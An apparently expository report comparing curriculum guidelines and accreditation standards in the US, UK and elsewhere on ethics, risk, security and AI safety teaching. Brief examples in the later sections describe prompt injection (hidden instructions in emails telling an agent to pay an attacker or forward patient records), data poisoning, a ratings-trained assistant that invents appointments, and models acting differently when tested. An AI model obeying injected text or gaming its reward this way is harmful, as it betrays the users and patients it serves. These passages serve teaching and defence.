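### The joint task force on data science

ACM planned from the start to invite societies outside computing to help write a complete data science curriculum. Leidig, Doyle and Servin presented that work in February 2026 in *An Introduction to the Joint Taskforce on Undergraduate Data Science Curriculum* (2026). ACM's Education Board chartered the joint task force in 2023. Five organizations have joined ACM:

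- the Academic Data Science Alliance
- the American Statistical Association
- the Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences (INFORMS)
- the Mathematical Association of America
- the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics

The task force has consulted widely. Its survey, which Piercey (2025) presented in *MAA CRAFTY Survey on DS in First Two Years*, asked people to label each knowledge area as required, recommended or elective and to name any that were missing. INFORMS invited its members to sessions on a draft that separates required from elective topics. In March 2026, the American Statistical Association announced an online town hall and a public version of the draft knowledge units (LaLonde, 2026, *Competencies for Undergraduate Data Science Curricula*).

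The final recommendations were still unpublished in 2026, according to *Emerging Models for a Second Undergraduate Course in Data Science*. The announcements don't show where ethics, fairness or model evaluation rank in the draft.

A separate survey by the Mathematical Association of America suggests that many institutions don't see ethics as part of the definition of data science. Piercey reports that 25 respondents gave their institution's definition, and only two of these mentioned ethics. However, ethics was one of the subjects in which respondents wanted to develop new courses.

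### The 2025 summit on AI education

The Computing Research Association (CRA) brought together people from universities, industry and government in San Francisco on July 28–31, 2025. CRA's education fellows summarized the sessions, and the speakers could correct the summaries. The resulting *CRA Summit Report on AI Undergraduate and Graduate Education and Research* (Tadimalla, Jones and colleagues, 2025) has eight main recommendations on undergraduate education and six on graduate education and research.

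One undergraduate recommendation is that universities should teach responsible and ethical AI throughout the AI curriculum, not only in a separate ethics course. Panelists from universities and industry agreed on this, and one session dealt entirely with how to do it. The recommendation covers all AI undergraduates but doesn't specify what they should be able to do. None of the eight recommendations mentions safety, robustness or model testing.

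In the graduate recommendations, participants called for researchers to ensure "rigorous evaluation of models". They also discussed advanced courses on interpretable machine learning and the responsible deployment of AI. Undergraduates need some of this too, since many will release models without going to graduate school.

The summit also included early results from a survey of AI teaching at 207 US universities, each with at least 150 computer science graduates a year. At the 113 schools analyzed for prerequisites, students had to wait an average of 4.4 semesters before they could take an AI course, mainly because they first had to take mathematics and programming courses. At some schools the wait was seven semesters. A department that followed the summit's advice would need to begin teaching responsible AI in programming and statistics courses, or many students would reach their third year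 without studying it.

### The LEVEL UP AI recommendations

LEVEL UP AI, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, has gone further toward defining an AI degree. CRA and New Mexico State University held design workshops in Atlanta in December 2025 and Phoenix in January 2026. Twenty-nine people from 29 institutions took part in the curriculum sessions, which led to CRA's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026).

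The participants used backward design, in which teachers first decide what students should know and be able to do at the end, then plan the teaching to get them there. The published recommendations cover only part of that process, listing subjects but no outcomes, hours or methods of assessment.

CRA recommends eight foundational areas for any AI program and six supplementary areas that may be essential in some programs and optional in others. It uses the word "pathway" for all specialized AI programs and doesn't set separate requirements for majors and minors. A department can teach an area as a full course, as part of one or as a short module. These are the areas closest to ethics, safety, evaluation and risk:

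| Area | What CRA includes | For every AI program? |
|---|---|---|
| Human Centered AI and Ethics | Human-computer interaction, fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics | Yes |
| AI Applications and Systems | Software design, embedded AI and agentic AI | Yes |
| Professional Skills | Critical thinking, systems thinking, communication and teamwork | Yes |
| Security and Privacy in AI Systems | No details | No |
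| Data for AI | Analysis, management, governance and big data | No |
| AI Sustainability and Maintainability | No details | No |

The other five foundational areas are mathematics, core computer science, symbolic AI, machine learning and generative AI. A teacher could fit evaluation into machine learning or generative AI, but CRA doesn't list it under either, and doesn't mention safety or risk anywhere in the recommendations. CRA also gives departments seven questions to consider when planning a program, which cover matters such as staffing, prerequisites and links with industry, but not ethics or harm.

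CRA is more specific on ethics than ABET's AI criteria because it names fairness, accountability and transparency. It recommends less on security, which it makes supplementary, while ABET's AI criteria include "secure" AI.

CRA's choice is hard to justify for agentic AI (software that takes actions on a user's behalf), which CRA includes in a foundational area. A student could learn to build an agent that reads a company's email and pays its bills, but never learn that a stranger could send an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to pay him.

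AI degrees do not yet seem to have a model curriculum comparable to CS2023. CRA cites none and says that deciding what an AI graduate should know is one of the core challenges for universities. ACM, AAAI, IEEE or a national body may be preparing one. For now, a department designing an AI major has CRA's short list of subjects and ABET's criteria, neither of which is very detailed.

### Testing a model on unfamiliar data

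The guidelines differ most clearly on whether students must test a model on data unlike its training data. Suppose a student trains a model to predict which of a city's water pipes will burst, using repair records from the old town, where the pipes are iron. The model does well on the records she set aside for testing but misses most of the bursts in the new suburbs, where the pipes are plastic. Like the bridge model's failure in winter, this is an example of distribution shift.

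ACM's 2019 draft would have helped her only in part. It expects every graduate to keep test data separate, understand the trade-off between fitting the training data and generalizing to new data, and judge the quality of the test data. But its examples of quality are the number of records and the balance between classes, and her old-town records could meet both criteria. The robustness material tells students to look for a model's "blind spot", which is the right habit, but a student who had practiced it only on malicious software might not think to apply it to pipes, where there is no attacker.

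ABET's data science criteria come closer because they require students to study representativeness. A student who had studied it would compare her records with the pipes the city has and notice that none of the records involve plastic. She could then warn the company that the model was untested in the suburbs. Studying fairness would help her less, because she couldn't compare error rates between districts without records of bursts from both. ABET's AI criteria require students to evaluate their systems but don't mention representativeness, so a data science student has a better chance of catching this mistake than an AI student.

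CRA's recommendations would not require either student to catch it. Machine learning is a foundational area, but CRA lets each department decide what it covers. Monitoring the model after release would probably come under maintainability, which is supplementary. The summit addressed its call for rigorous evaluation to researchers.

The joint task force may be best placed to make this kind of testing explicit. Statisticians have long studied when conclusions about one population apply to another, and they now have a formal role in writing the data science curriculum. The task force could ask every student to test a model on data from a place or period that the training data did not cover. The student in the pipe example would then have had to ask the water company for some repair records from the suburbs.

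## Accreditation requirements outside the United States

Accreditors in many other countries word their ethics requirements similarly to ABET, partly because they belong to the same international agreements. The United Kingdom goes further than ABET on risk management by making it a separate learning outcome for every accredited engineering degree, though not for every computing degree. Neither the UK's learning outcomes nor the international agreements mention AI safety.

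### The Washington Accord

The Washington Accord is an agreement among national bodies that accredit engineering degrees. Each body accepts the others' decisions, so an engineer with an accredited degree from Japan can apply for registration in Canada without proving that her degree covered enough engineering. She may still need to gain local experience or pass an exam on Canadian law. Members include ABET and accreditors in the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, India and China.

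Members do not have to require identical degrees. The Accord relies on "substantial equivalence", which means that graduates from any member country should be ready to start work and train toward professional registration. The members have agreed on a list of graduate attributes that describes this standard. The current list, in the International Engineering Alliance's *Graduate Attributes and Professional Competences* (2021), has 11 attributes. Five of them concern ethics, society or the careful use of technology:

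- **Design:** graduates give appropriate consideration to public health and safety, along with lifetime cost, carbon emissions, and cultural and environmental effects.
- **Tools:** they recognize the limitations of the tools they use, including tools for prediction and modeling.
- **The engineer and the world:** they evaluate how their solutions affect society, the economy, health and safety, the law and the environment.
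- **Ethics:** they apply ethical principles, commit to professional ethics, obey the relevant laws and understand the need for diversity and inclusion.
- **Lifelong learning:** they can adapt to new technologies and think critically about technological change.

A program should be able to assess all five outcomes. None requires a separate ethics course, because the Alliance leaves the design of the degree to the university.

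The 11 attributes do not mention AI or risk, although the document's introduction says that engineers must "manage risks throughout the entire lifecycle of a system". The attribute on tools is probably the most useful for teaching AI safety. To meet it, for example, a mechanical engineering student who uses a trained model to predict when turbine blades will crack should know that the model may be wrong about blades made from an alloy that was not in its training data.

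The Alliance wrote its first list in 2005 and revised it in 2009 and 2013. In November 2019 it formed a working group with the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, and UNESCO supported the work. According to the International Engineering Alliance's *IEA, UNESCO & WFEO*, the group's main aims were to reflect contemporary values and employers' needs and to advance the United Nations' goals for sustainable development. The members approved the new list in June 2021, about 17 months before the release of ChatGPT. The revision therefore includes a good deal on sustainability and inclusion but covers AI only as one of many possible "new and emerging technologies".

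### The Seoul Accord

The equivalent agreement for computing is the Seoul Accord, which accreditors from the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea launched in December 2008. Its first chair wrote much of its text and says in ABET's *Turner Steps Down as Seoul Accord Chair* that he used the Washington Accord documents as a guide.

The graduate attributes in *Section D* of the Seoul Accord resemble those of the Washington Accord. Computing graduates should "understand and commit to professional ethics", understand and assess societal, health, safety, legal and cultural issues, and know the limitations of their tools. When they design a system, they should give appropriate consideration to public health and safety. The list does not mention risk or AI, and it lacks the Washington Accord's newer material on carbon emissions and on diversity as part of ethics.

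ABET helped found the Seoul Accord, but its own computing criteria require less than these attributes. They leave public safety out of the design outcome and treat effects on society as a topic that programs don't have to assess.

The Seoul Accord lets members add emphasis to an attribute when they apply it to a particular subject, but they must not ignore any part of it. ABET could argue that its ethics outcome covers public safety indirectly, and that members compare how well degrees prepare graduates rather than how closely the criteria match. ABET has remained a full member since 2008, so the attributes evidently give a national accreditor considerable freedom to use weaker wording.

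### Ethics, risk and security in UK engineering degrees

The Engineering Council, which regulates the engineering profession in the UK, sets the learning outcomes for degrees and licenses professional bodies to accredit them. The fourth edition of its standard, Accreditation of Higher Education Programmes (AHEP), has 18 outcomes for an honours degree on the route to Chartered Engineer, the UK's senior professional title for engineers, and every graduate must meet all of them.

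The current wording comes from the Engineering Council's *Defining characteristics and Learning outcomes* (2020), which the Council last revised in August 2025. Four of the outcomes cover matters that ABET's engineering commission mostly combines in its outcomes on design and ethics:

| Outcome | What an honours graduate must do | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Evaluate the environmental and societal impact of solutions to complex problems, and minimize harm | Bachelor's degree |
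| Ethics | Analyze ethical concerns and make "reasoned ethical choices informed by professional codes of conduct" | Bachelor's degree |
| Risk | "Use a risk management process to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks" in a project or activity | Bachelor's degree |
| Security | "Adopt a holistic and proportionate approach to the mitigation of security risks" | First year or earlier |

Because the outcomes are separate, it is hard for a department to cover them all with one lecture or assignment. Suppose a student uses 20 years of rainfall records to train a system to predict when a water company should lower a reservoir before a storm. For the ethics outcome, she might decide whether to warn people downstream that the system is experimental. For security, she would consider whether someone could send it false rain gauge readings. For risk, she would have to consider what happens in a storm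 worse than any in her records, how likely such a storm is, and what the company should do about it.

The risk outcome is closer to AI safety than anything in ABET's general criteria for computing, because it covers unintended failures and requires students to address them. Earlier editions required students only to understand risk. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), which accredits engineering degrees for the Council, explains in *AHEP4 the small print for HEIs* that students must now evaluate and mitigate risks. It adds that safety notices and induction sessions in laboratories "have nothing to do with" this outcome.

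The IET's *Guidance on Teaching and Assessment of AHEP LOs 9 & 10* (2024) also recommends two established techniques from safety engineering. In failure modes and effects analysis, a student lists the ways each part of a system can fail and works out the consequences. In fault-tree analysis, the student starts with the harm and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

A fault tree for the reservoir might show that a flood needs two failures: the model misses a severe storm, and the operator on duty fails to overrule it. If the model misses one severe storm in 50 and operators catch nine out of ten misses, both failures happen in about one severe storm in 500. But operators who have watched the model succeed for years may stop checking it. If they catch only half of its misses, the figure rises to one in 100. A student who worked through this would learn why human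 oversight can be weaker in practice than it looks in a design document.

The guidance also recommends teaching students about the risks of AI. Its examples include the reinforcement of biases, privacy and security problems, copyright infringement, outputs that nobody can trace, and the poisoning of training data. The examples leave out models that fail on unfamiliar data and systems that pursue badly chosen objectives. Teaching about these risks is only recommended, so an engineering department can ignore the guidance on them and keep its accreditation.

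A department can meet the risk outcome without teaching about AI. The Engineering Council defines risks as "the effects of uncertainty", which covers late deliveries and budget overruns as well as floods. A student could write a risk assessment for her final project that lists a broken laptop, a busy supervisor and a missed deadline, with a plan for each. An assessor might want to see more technical risks, and the IET recommends covering them across the curriculum, but none of them has to come from an AI system.

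The security outcome has a different weakness, which is that the Engineering Council uses the same wording for it at every level, from technicians to master's graduates. The Council acknowledges that a university could therefore meet the outcome in the first year of a degree, although many may think their students need something more sophisticated. The IET's 2024 guidance also gave first-year level as the minimum for risk, but the Council's current table sets it at the level of a full bachelor's degree.

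The August 2025 revision clarified these levels but did not add AI to any outcome. The IET still uses the fourth edition for accreditation in 2026–27.

### BCS accreditation of computing degrees

BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, handles most accreditation of computing degrees in the UK and works with more than 100 universities. It visits each university every five years. Its panels consist of academics and one person from industry, and typically spend one day at the university, compared with about three days for an ABET visit.

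The BCS's *Academic Accreditation Guidelines* (2022) set out the criteria for degrees that lead to Chartered IT Professional (CITP), the professional title for computing. BCS still directed universities to them in July 2026. One criterion requires students to be able to recognize the "legal, social, ethical, and professional issues" in the use of computer technology and be guided by appropriate practices. Two further criteria cover information security. The undergraduate criteria do not mention AI, public safety or risk.

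BCS is stricter than ABET about who must meet its criteria. ABET lets a program assess a sample of its students, whereas a UK department may claim to meet a BCS criterion only if it covers and assesses the criterion for every student. Many UK universities let students graduate after narrowly failing one module if their other results are good. If that module contains most of the ethics teaching, BCS can require students to pass it.

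BCS requires less of students than ABET does. ABET requires them to make informed judgments based on legal and ethical principles, while BCS requires them to recognize issues and follow good practice. A student who identified a copyright problem in a project and chose a suitable license would probably meet the BCS criterion without having to weigh competing duties.

Some of the technical criteria could support teaching on AI safety. Students must analyze how far a system meets the criteria for its "current use and future development", and must be able to deploy and maintain systems despite technical uncertainty. For example, a lecturer could ask whether a model that sorts recycling would still work after manufacturers changed their packaging. But a lecturer could also meet both requirements with an ordinary database, without covering AI.

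If a university wants its computing degree to count toward Chartered Engineer as well as CITP, the degree must meet the Engineering Council's 18 outcomes in addition to the BCS criteria. A BSc in artificial intelligence, for example, must teach students to use a risk management process if the university applies for partial recognition toward Chartered Engineer, but not if it applies for CITP alone, although graduates may apply for the same jobs in either case. The UK requirements therefore depend on which professional title the university seeks, whereas in the United States a similar difference usually follows from the degree's name.

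BCS does include risk management in its CITP criteria for specialist master's degrees, which build on an earlier degree in computing or a related subject. It seems odd to wait until then, because many people who build AI systems will never take a master's degree, and the guidelines describe an appreciation of risk as part of the normal approach to designing computer systems.

BCS has no counterpart to ABET's planned criteria for AI degrees. An AI degree must meet the same CITP criteria as an information systems degree, interpreted to suit its title, and none of these criteria requires teaching specific to AI.

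### The national benchmark for computing

UK computing departments also work from a benchmark statement, a description of what graduates in a subject should typically know and be able to do. Academics in each subject write these statements, and the Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA) coordinates them. The current statement for computing is *Subject Benchmark Statement Computing* (2022).

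The benchmark statement is similar to a model curriculum, but BCS gives it more force than CS2023 has in the United States. BCS expects accredited degrees to meet the benchmark, and normally allows no more than a third of an undergraduate degree to fall outside its scope. A change to the statement could therefore affect accreditation even if BCS doesn't change its own criteria.

QAA published the computing statement on March 30, 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The statement's themes for the whole subject include equality, sustainable development and enterprise. Since then, QAA has made generative AI one of five themes that revisions of its statements must take into account, and the art and design statement now discusses it. QAA has not revised the computing statement, and computing is not among the subjects it is reviewing in 2026–27.

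UK art and design departments have newer national guidance on generative AI than computing departments do. The next computing statement will presumably cover generative AI too, but it could easily focus on how students use chatbots in their coursework. If QAA wanted computing departments to teach the testing and control of AI systems, it would have to add material on these topics.

### European labels and other members of the accords

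Universities in Europe can also seek a label that several countries recognize, such as Euro-Inf for informatics degrees or EUR-ACE for engineering degrees. National accreditors usually award these labels alongside their own approval. According to BCS's *Academic accreditation*, BCS is one of three bodies that award Euro-Inf. If BCS has already accredited a degree, the university can request the label by emailing the degree's title, length and mode of study. For these UK degrees, the label seems to add international recognition without another detailed review of how the department teaches ethics.

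The national computing accreditors in Canada, Australia and Japan helped found the Seoul Accord. Its attributes are a reasonable guide to the minimum that computing students there should learn about ethics: an assessed commitment to professional ethics and an ability to assess effects on society. But each accreditor writes its own criteria, which may go further than the accord or, like some of ABET's, be worded more weakly.

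India and China belong to the Washington Accord. Many computer science students in both countries take engineering degrees, so the countries' accreditors can review these programs as engineering. The requirement to teach public safety may therefore be stronger for an accredited Indian engineering program in computer science than for an American program with almost the same courses under ABET's computing criteria.

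The international attributes and the UK standards compare as follows:

| Standard | Ethics | Effects on society | Risk management | Public health and safety in design | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Accord | Assessed outcome | Assessed outcome | Only in the introduction | Yes | Not named |
| Seoul Accord | Assessed outcome | Assessed outcome | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Engineering Council, honours degrees | Assessed outcome | Assessed outcome | Assessed outcome | Yes, as "health and safety" | Not named |
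| BCS, honours degrees for CITP | Part of one assessed criterion | Part of the same criterion | Not in the criteria | Not in the criteria | Not named |

### How far countries can diverge

The accords put more pressure on a country that wants to require less than on one that wants to require more. Ozguler (2024), in a talk for the Chilean accreditor Acredita CI, quoted the rule that a member's outcomes must be "substantially equivalent" to the graduate attributes. Besides the wording of the outcomes, members consider a program's staff, teaching and assessment. An accreditor that dropped ethics would clearly have trouble meeting the rule, but one that made its ethics outcome slightly vaguer probably would not.

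The 2021 attributes include an understanding of the need for diversity and inclusion, and Ozguler gave 2026 as the year by which members should be using outcomes consistent with them. ABET removed its diversity requirements in February 2025, while the Engineering Council still requires honours graduates on the chartered route to "adopt an inclusive approach to engineering practice". If the members apply the 2021 attributes strictly, they could question ABET about the removal.

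The accord may already have influenced ABET's engineering criteria. For 2026–27, ABET restored the phrase "diverse groups of stakeholders", which also appears in the International Engineering Alliance's definition of a complex problem. ABET may have wanted to keep its wording close to the alliance's.

The Washington and Seoul Accords wouldn't prevent a country from requiring AI safety. The UK made risk and security separate outcomes although neither is a separate attribute in the Washington Accord, and the Seoul Accord expressly lets members add attributes for particular programs. But a new national requirement wouldn't apply to graduates from abroad. If the UK required every computing student to test models on unfamiliar data, it would still recognize American degrees that had never taught this, so a British employer couldn't assume that everyone with a recognized degree had the skill.

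Changing the shared attributes would solve that problem, but slowly. The International Engineering Alliance wants the attributes to stay valid for a long time and changes them only after "considerable debate". The last revision came eight years after the previous one, and members had about five years to adopt it. At the same pace, the next revision would arrive in 2029 and not reach every member's criteria until about 2034.

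## How security became a required subject in computing degrees

Security grew from a few hours in the 2001 model curriculum into a required topic for every computing degree that ABET accredits. That took about 18 years, a good deal of government money and a long effort to agree on what students should learn. In several ways, AI safety today resembles security in 2013, but parts of alignment still lack the accepted methods and tests that make security teachable.

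### Scattered topics in 2001 and 2008

ACM and IEEE-CS began work on the Joint Task Force on Computing Curricula's *Computing Curricula 2001* (2001) in the fall of 1998. The finished curriculum had no knowledge area for security. It gave network security three core hours and made most other security topics elective. The outline in the University of Cambridge's *Computer Science Curricula 2001* shows no core hours for cryptographic algorithms or operating system security, but six for concurrency (handling several tasks at once). A student could therefore graduate without learning how an operating system stops one user from reading another's files.

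The interim revision, ACM and IEEE Computer Society's *Computer Science Curriculum 2008* (2008), made security a larger part of the core but still spread it across subjects. Of the four core units on security, two were in programming, one in operating systems and one in networking. Digital forensics, security models and cryptographic algorithms were electives. The programming units were probably the most important addition, because they put secure coding among the fundamentals that students learn first.

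Security teachers had meanwhile been trying to agree on what their subject should cover. Davis and Dark reported in 2002 that academics and practitioners had spent two years in workshops on a common body of knowledge for security, which they hoped to turn into undergraduate and graduate curricula. Cooper's curricular guidelines of 2010 divided the field into 11 areas, including cryptography, access control and risk management. ACM could therefore draw on about a decade of discussion when it next revised its whole curriculum.

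### A knowledge area of its own in 2013

The steering committee for the 2013 curriculum started work in fall 2010, and security came up as a possible new knowledge area at its first meeting. *Information Assurance and Security in the ACM/IEEE CS2013* (Dodge, 2013), an insider's account, reports that the committee then surveyed more than 3,500 institutions about which areas of knowledge had become more or less important. Only 201 replied, and more than half of those were research universities. Dodge says the survey and the committee's own analysis both made it clear that security was essential. But with a response rate below 6 percent, the survey is weak evidence of what most departments wanted, and it probably confirmed what some of the committee already believed.

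In June 2011, attendees at an international conference on security education discussed the proposal and settled on the name "Information Assurance and Security". Dodge thought computer scientists should now ask how secure almost any program was, just as they had long asked how fast it ran.

The content changed considerably during drafting. The table compares the required hours in an early draft, *Strawman IAS*, with those in the final 2013 curriculum and in CS2023.

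| Subject | Early draft for 2013 | 2013 curriculum | CS2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concepts and threats | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Network security | 5 | 2 | 0, now under networking |
| Secure design and coding | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Cryptography | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethics, law and society | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 6 |

The early draft gave more than half its hours to networks and made secure software design an elective. The final version gave the most time to designing and writing secure software, which is closer to the work most computer science graduates do.

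Only three of the nine hours were first-tier, the level that every department was supposed to teach in full. The final chapter, in ACM's *PS*, also counts 63.5 hours in other knowledge areas where security is relevant. A lecturer could teach nearly all of these hours without mentioning an attacker. They include eight hours on general development methods, such as testing and debugging, and four on object-oriented programming. Only two hours belong to a unit with "security" in its name, the one on operating systems.

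The chapter also set modest goals for students. Of its 37 learning outcomes for the required topics, 33 require only "familiarity", which means knowing what a concept is. The other four require students to use what they have learned, for example by writing code that checks a user's input before acting on it.

### From the 2017 cybersecurity curriculum to ABET

The next step was a curriculum for whole degrees in cybersecurity. The Joint Task Force on Cybersecurity Education published *Cybersecurity Curricula 2017* (CSEC2017) on December 31, 2017. It divides the subject into eight areas, from the security of data and software to that of organizations and society. Six concepts apply to all eight: confidentiality, integrity, availability, risk, adversarial thinking and systems thinking.

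ABET's program criteria for cybersecurity degrees require the same six concepts and the same eight areas, in the same order. These matching lists are much stronger evidence of borrowing than the shared vocabulary in ABET's computer science criteria, because two committees are very unlikely to produce identical lists by chance. An accredited cybersecurity degree must include at least 45 semester credit hours of computing and cybersecurity, or about 15 courses, and 6 credit hours of mathematics. Graduates must be able to apply security principles "to maintain operations in the presence of risks and threats".

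Rajendra Raj of Rochester Institute of Technology worked on both kinds of standard. According to *Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023)* (Aly, Becker and colleagues, 2024), he chaired the ABET committee that developed the cybersecurity criteria and later led the Security area of CS2023.

When ABET shortened its list of student outcomes for the 2019–20 reviews, it removed security from the outcomes and made "principles and practices for secure computing" a required topic for all computing degrees. Security now had its own line in the criteria, but programs no longer had to assess whether students had learned anything about it. ABET later widened the topic to "security and privacy in computing". Its program criteria for computer science degrees add no further security requirements.

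### Fewer hours but harder tasks in CS2023

CS2023 also drew on CSEC2017. A draft of its security chapter, ACM's *SEC* (2022), says the committee was applying the 2017 guidelines through "the disciplinary lens of computer science". The final chapter keeps CSEC2017's six concepts and adds a seventh, human-centered thinking, because security also depends on people.

The required time nevertheless fell from nine hours to six, partly because network security moved to the networking area. The security chapter of CS2023's *Body of Knowledge* estimates that security relies on another 28 CS Core hours in other areas, after removing obvious duplicates. Many of these hours cover background material. The cryptography unit, for example, has one hour of its own and draws on eight hours of mathematics.

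Six hours is not much time for the required topics. The unit on foundations has one hour for seven topics, including denial-of-service attacks, access control and the effects of AI on security and privacy. It can build on seven hours elsewhere, but only if lecturers in programming and operating systems have covered the relevant material. CS2023 suggests spreading the six hours across existing courses or creating a full security course. The topics it lists for that course add up to 66 hours, about one and a half times what a normal course can hold, so the teacher has to choose among them.

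With its 35 KA Core hours, the area comes to 41 hours, or roughly one course.

CS2023 expects students to do more with the time than the 2013 curriculum did. The 2013 curriculum required students to describe a system's likely attackers. In CS2023, one of the illustrative outcomes for every student is to create a threat model, which sets out what needs protection, who might attack it, how, and which defenses would help. Another is to evaluate a program for buffer overflows, in which too much input overwrites nearby memory, and to rewrite the program to prevent them.

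Some of this material could support teaching on AI safety. One CS Core topic is building systems that "remain dependable despite errors, accidents, or malicious adversaries", which includes failures that no attacker caused. The KA Core includes an outcome on predicting emergent behavior in AI and machine learning. A department could teach the CS Core topic with a database example and omit the KA Core outcome, but a lecturer would have good grounds to discuss unreliable AI systems in a security course.

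### What moved security into the requirements

Curriculum committees most often cite attacks as the reason for requiring security, but attacks can't be the whole explanation. CS2023's security chapter opens with "rampant attacks on and breaches of" critical infrastructure, and Raj makes the same point in Aly and colleagues' paper. Yet ACM didn't give security its own area until 25 years after the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers in November 1988. Incidents made the subject look important but didn't settle what students should learn about it.

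Government agencies helped make security a required subject. The US National Security Agency (NSA) began designating universities as centers of academic excellence in the late 1990s. To qualify, a university has to meet the agency's curriculum requirements. The designation gave departments a reason to expand their security teaching long before ABET did. Since the early 2000s, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has also paid for the degrees of students who agree to work in government security for a period, through its Scholarship for Service program.

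The documents show some of this influence. Dodge takes his definition of "information assurance" from the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the 2013 curriculum uses almost the same words. The NSF, the NSA and Intel helped pay for CSEC2017, which supplied the lists in ABET's cybersecurity criteria and much of the framework for CS2023's security area. Public money therefore contributed fairly directly to an accreditation requirement, though only for cybersecurity degrees.

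The evidence on employers is less direct. Dodge's survey went mainly to department chairs and directors of undergraduate studies. Employers' needs came in later, through a US government framework that lists the knowledge and skills for each kind of cybersecurity job. CS2023 compares its security content with this framework, the NSA's requirements and a European framework intended partly to address a shortage of cybersecurity staff. It says the similarities and differences "informed" the chapter but doesn't identify a topic that changed as a result.

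Steady work on a common body of knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much as demand. The International Federation for Information Processing's working group on security education, which organized the 2011 conference, also endorsed CSEC2017. Many of the arguments about content took place before ABET needed a list short enough for accreditation criteria.

ABET does not explain in its criteria why it added a security topic for all computing degrees. It may have been responding to the same attacks, to CSEC2017 or to its own member societies.

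### How many departments required a security course

In 2016, CloudPassage, a company that sold security software, carried out the best-known count of security requirements in highly ranked US computer science programs. None of the top ten required a security course for graduation, and the University of Michigan was the only one of the top 36 that did. Three of the top ten did not even offer security as an elective.

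ACM's 2013 curriculum made security a core area but did not ask for a separate course. By the time of CloudPassage's count three years later, it had evidently not led most of these departments to require one. A department could have taught all nine hours inside programming, networking and operating systems courses, and the count would have missed them. CloudPassage also had a commercial interest in showing that graduates lacked security skills, and highly ranked departments have the least need to follow a template. Without a matching count from before 2013, the figures can't show whether the new area had any effect.

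*Rethinking the Role of Security in Undergraduate Education* (2015) argued that universities were concentrating on future security specialists and neglecting other students. It called for applied security content even in introductory courses, because the way students first learn a subject influences how they think about it later. In *Using the CS2013 Body of Knowledge to Reflect on our Security Courses*, one institution compared its own curriculum with the 2013 recommendations, though a department that publishes such a comparison is probably more interested in security than most.

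No comparable count seems to exist from after ABET's change in 2019. It would have to cover course content as well as titles, since ABET, like ACM, lets departments spread security across the degree. Comparing accredited programs with similar unaccredited ones would also help, because employers and new attacks could have led both groups to teach more security.

### AI safety today and security in 2013

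When ACM created its security area, full agreement on a cybersecurity degree was still four years away. The early draft and the final version differed on whether cryptography and secure design should be required, but the committee had lists from earlier groups to work with.

Harper College's *Cyber AI Knowledge Units* (2024) is one of the more detailed lists of teaching content related to AI safety, though it was written for cybersecurity. It comes from an industry advisory group at the Illinois community college and has 22 units on the security of AI and the use of AI in cybersecurity. Students would build a threat model of an AI system, carry out a data-poisoning attack and then learn to detect and prevent one. Other topics include tracking distribution shift, testing models by attacking them, and retiring AI systems that don't meet an organization's standards. A department could use much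 of this to teach the "secure" part of ABET's planned AI criteria. But the list has no unit on systems that pursue a badly chosen objective, and no major computing society seems to have endorsed a list that includes one.

In 2013, security lecturers could choose from several established textbooks, including Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, then in its second edition, and Matt Bishop's *Computer Security*. AI safety has at least one textbook for students, Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, published in 2024. Lecturers can build a course on it, but they have had much less time to find out which explanations and exercises work.

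Security and AI safety are more alike in their shortage of teachers. Dodge warned in 2013 that many institutions lacked faculty with enough security experience to teach the subject across so many courses. ACM went ahead anyway, and the low number of required hours made that easier. Computing departments probably have even fewer specialists in AI safety. However, a machine learning lecturer who already teaches evaluation could learn fairly quickly to teach tests on unfamiliar data, but would need more preparation to teach alignment.

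Security graduates in 2013 could find work at almost any large organization, including banks, hospitals and government agencies. Jobs with "AI safety" in the title are concentrated in AI companies, research groups and a few government institutes. These titles understate the demand for the skills, since a hospital that buys a diagnostic model also needs somebody to test and monitor it. But a department chair can more easily show a dean advertisements for security analysts than evidence of demand for skills with no settled name.

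Security and AI safety differ more in public funding. Governments fund research on AI safety, but no program seems to support its teaching on the scale of the NSA's designations and the NSF's scholarships for security. A research grant can produce a better robustness test without changing the undergraduate curriculum. The security programs gave departments a reason to create courses because they paid students and rewarded universities for meeting curriculum requirements.

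Of these conditions, AI safety is least far behind security on incidents. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. The car's safety driver was not watching the road, so a lecturer could use the case to teach the weakness of human oversight as well as robustness.

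Security has a better system than AI for turning incidents into lessons. Since 1999, researchers and companies have assigned standard identification numbers to known software vulnerabilities, and a related catalog groups the mistakes that cause them. CS2023 expects students to find the problem in examples from such a catalog and explain how to avoid it. AI incident databases mostly collect reports of harm, and a report may not make clear whether the cause was the data, the objective or the way people used the system.

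### Where the comparison breaks down

Security has accepted methods that a student can practice in an afternoon. Suppose a clinic's staff look up patients by surname on a website that inserts whatever they type into a database command. An attacker types a surname, a quotation mark and a condition that is always true, and the database returns every patient's record. The standard fix is a parameterized query, which sends the surname separately from the command so that the database treats it only as data. The student can try the attack before and after the fix, and her teacher can mark the result.

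The fix removes a specific weakness, and security teachers agree on why it works. It doesn't make the website completely secure. Under the 2013 curriculum, students should know that no website can be.

Some of AI safety can be taught this way. Suppose the clinic adds a language model to sort its email, and an attacker sends a message telling the model to forward patients' records. The student can build a threat model, run the attack and measure how often it succeeds. She can also limit the damage by denying the model access to the records. This applies the principle of least privilege, a required topic since 2013. But the model receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text, and developers have no defense as dependable as the parameterized query.

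The comparison is weakest for alignment. If the clinic trains a booking assistant to earn high ratings from patients, the assistant may learn to promise early appointments that don't exist. A student could discover this by comparing its promises with the clinic's calendar, then change the reward. That would be a good exercise, but it works because the calendar contains the right answers. For a more capable system with broader tasks, nobody can write down every outcome people would want. A model that behaves well in tests may also behave differently in situations the tests did not include, or when it can detect a test.

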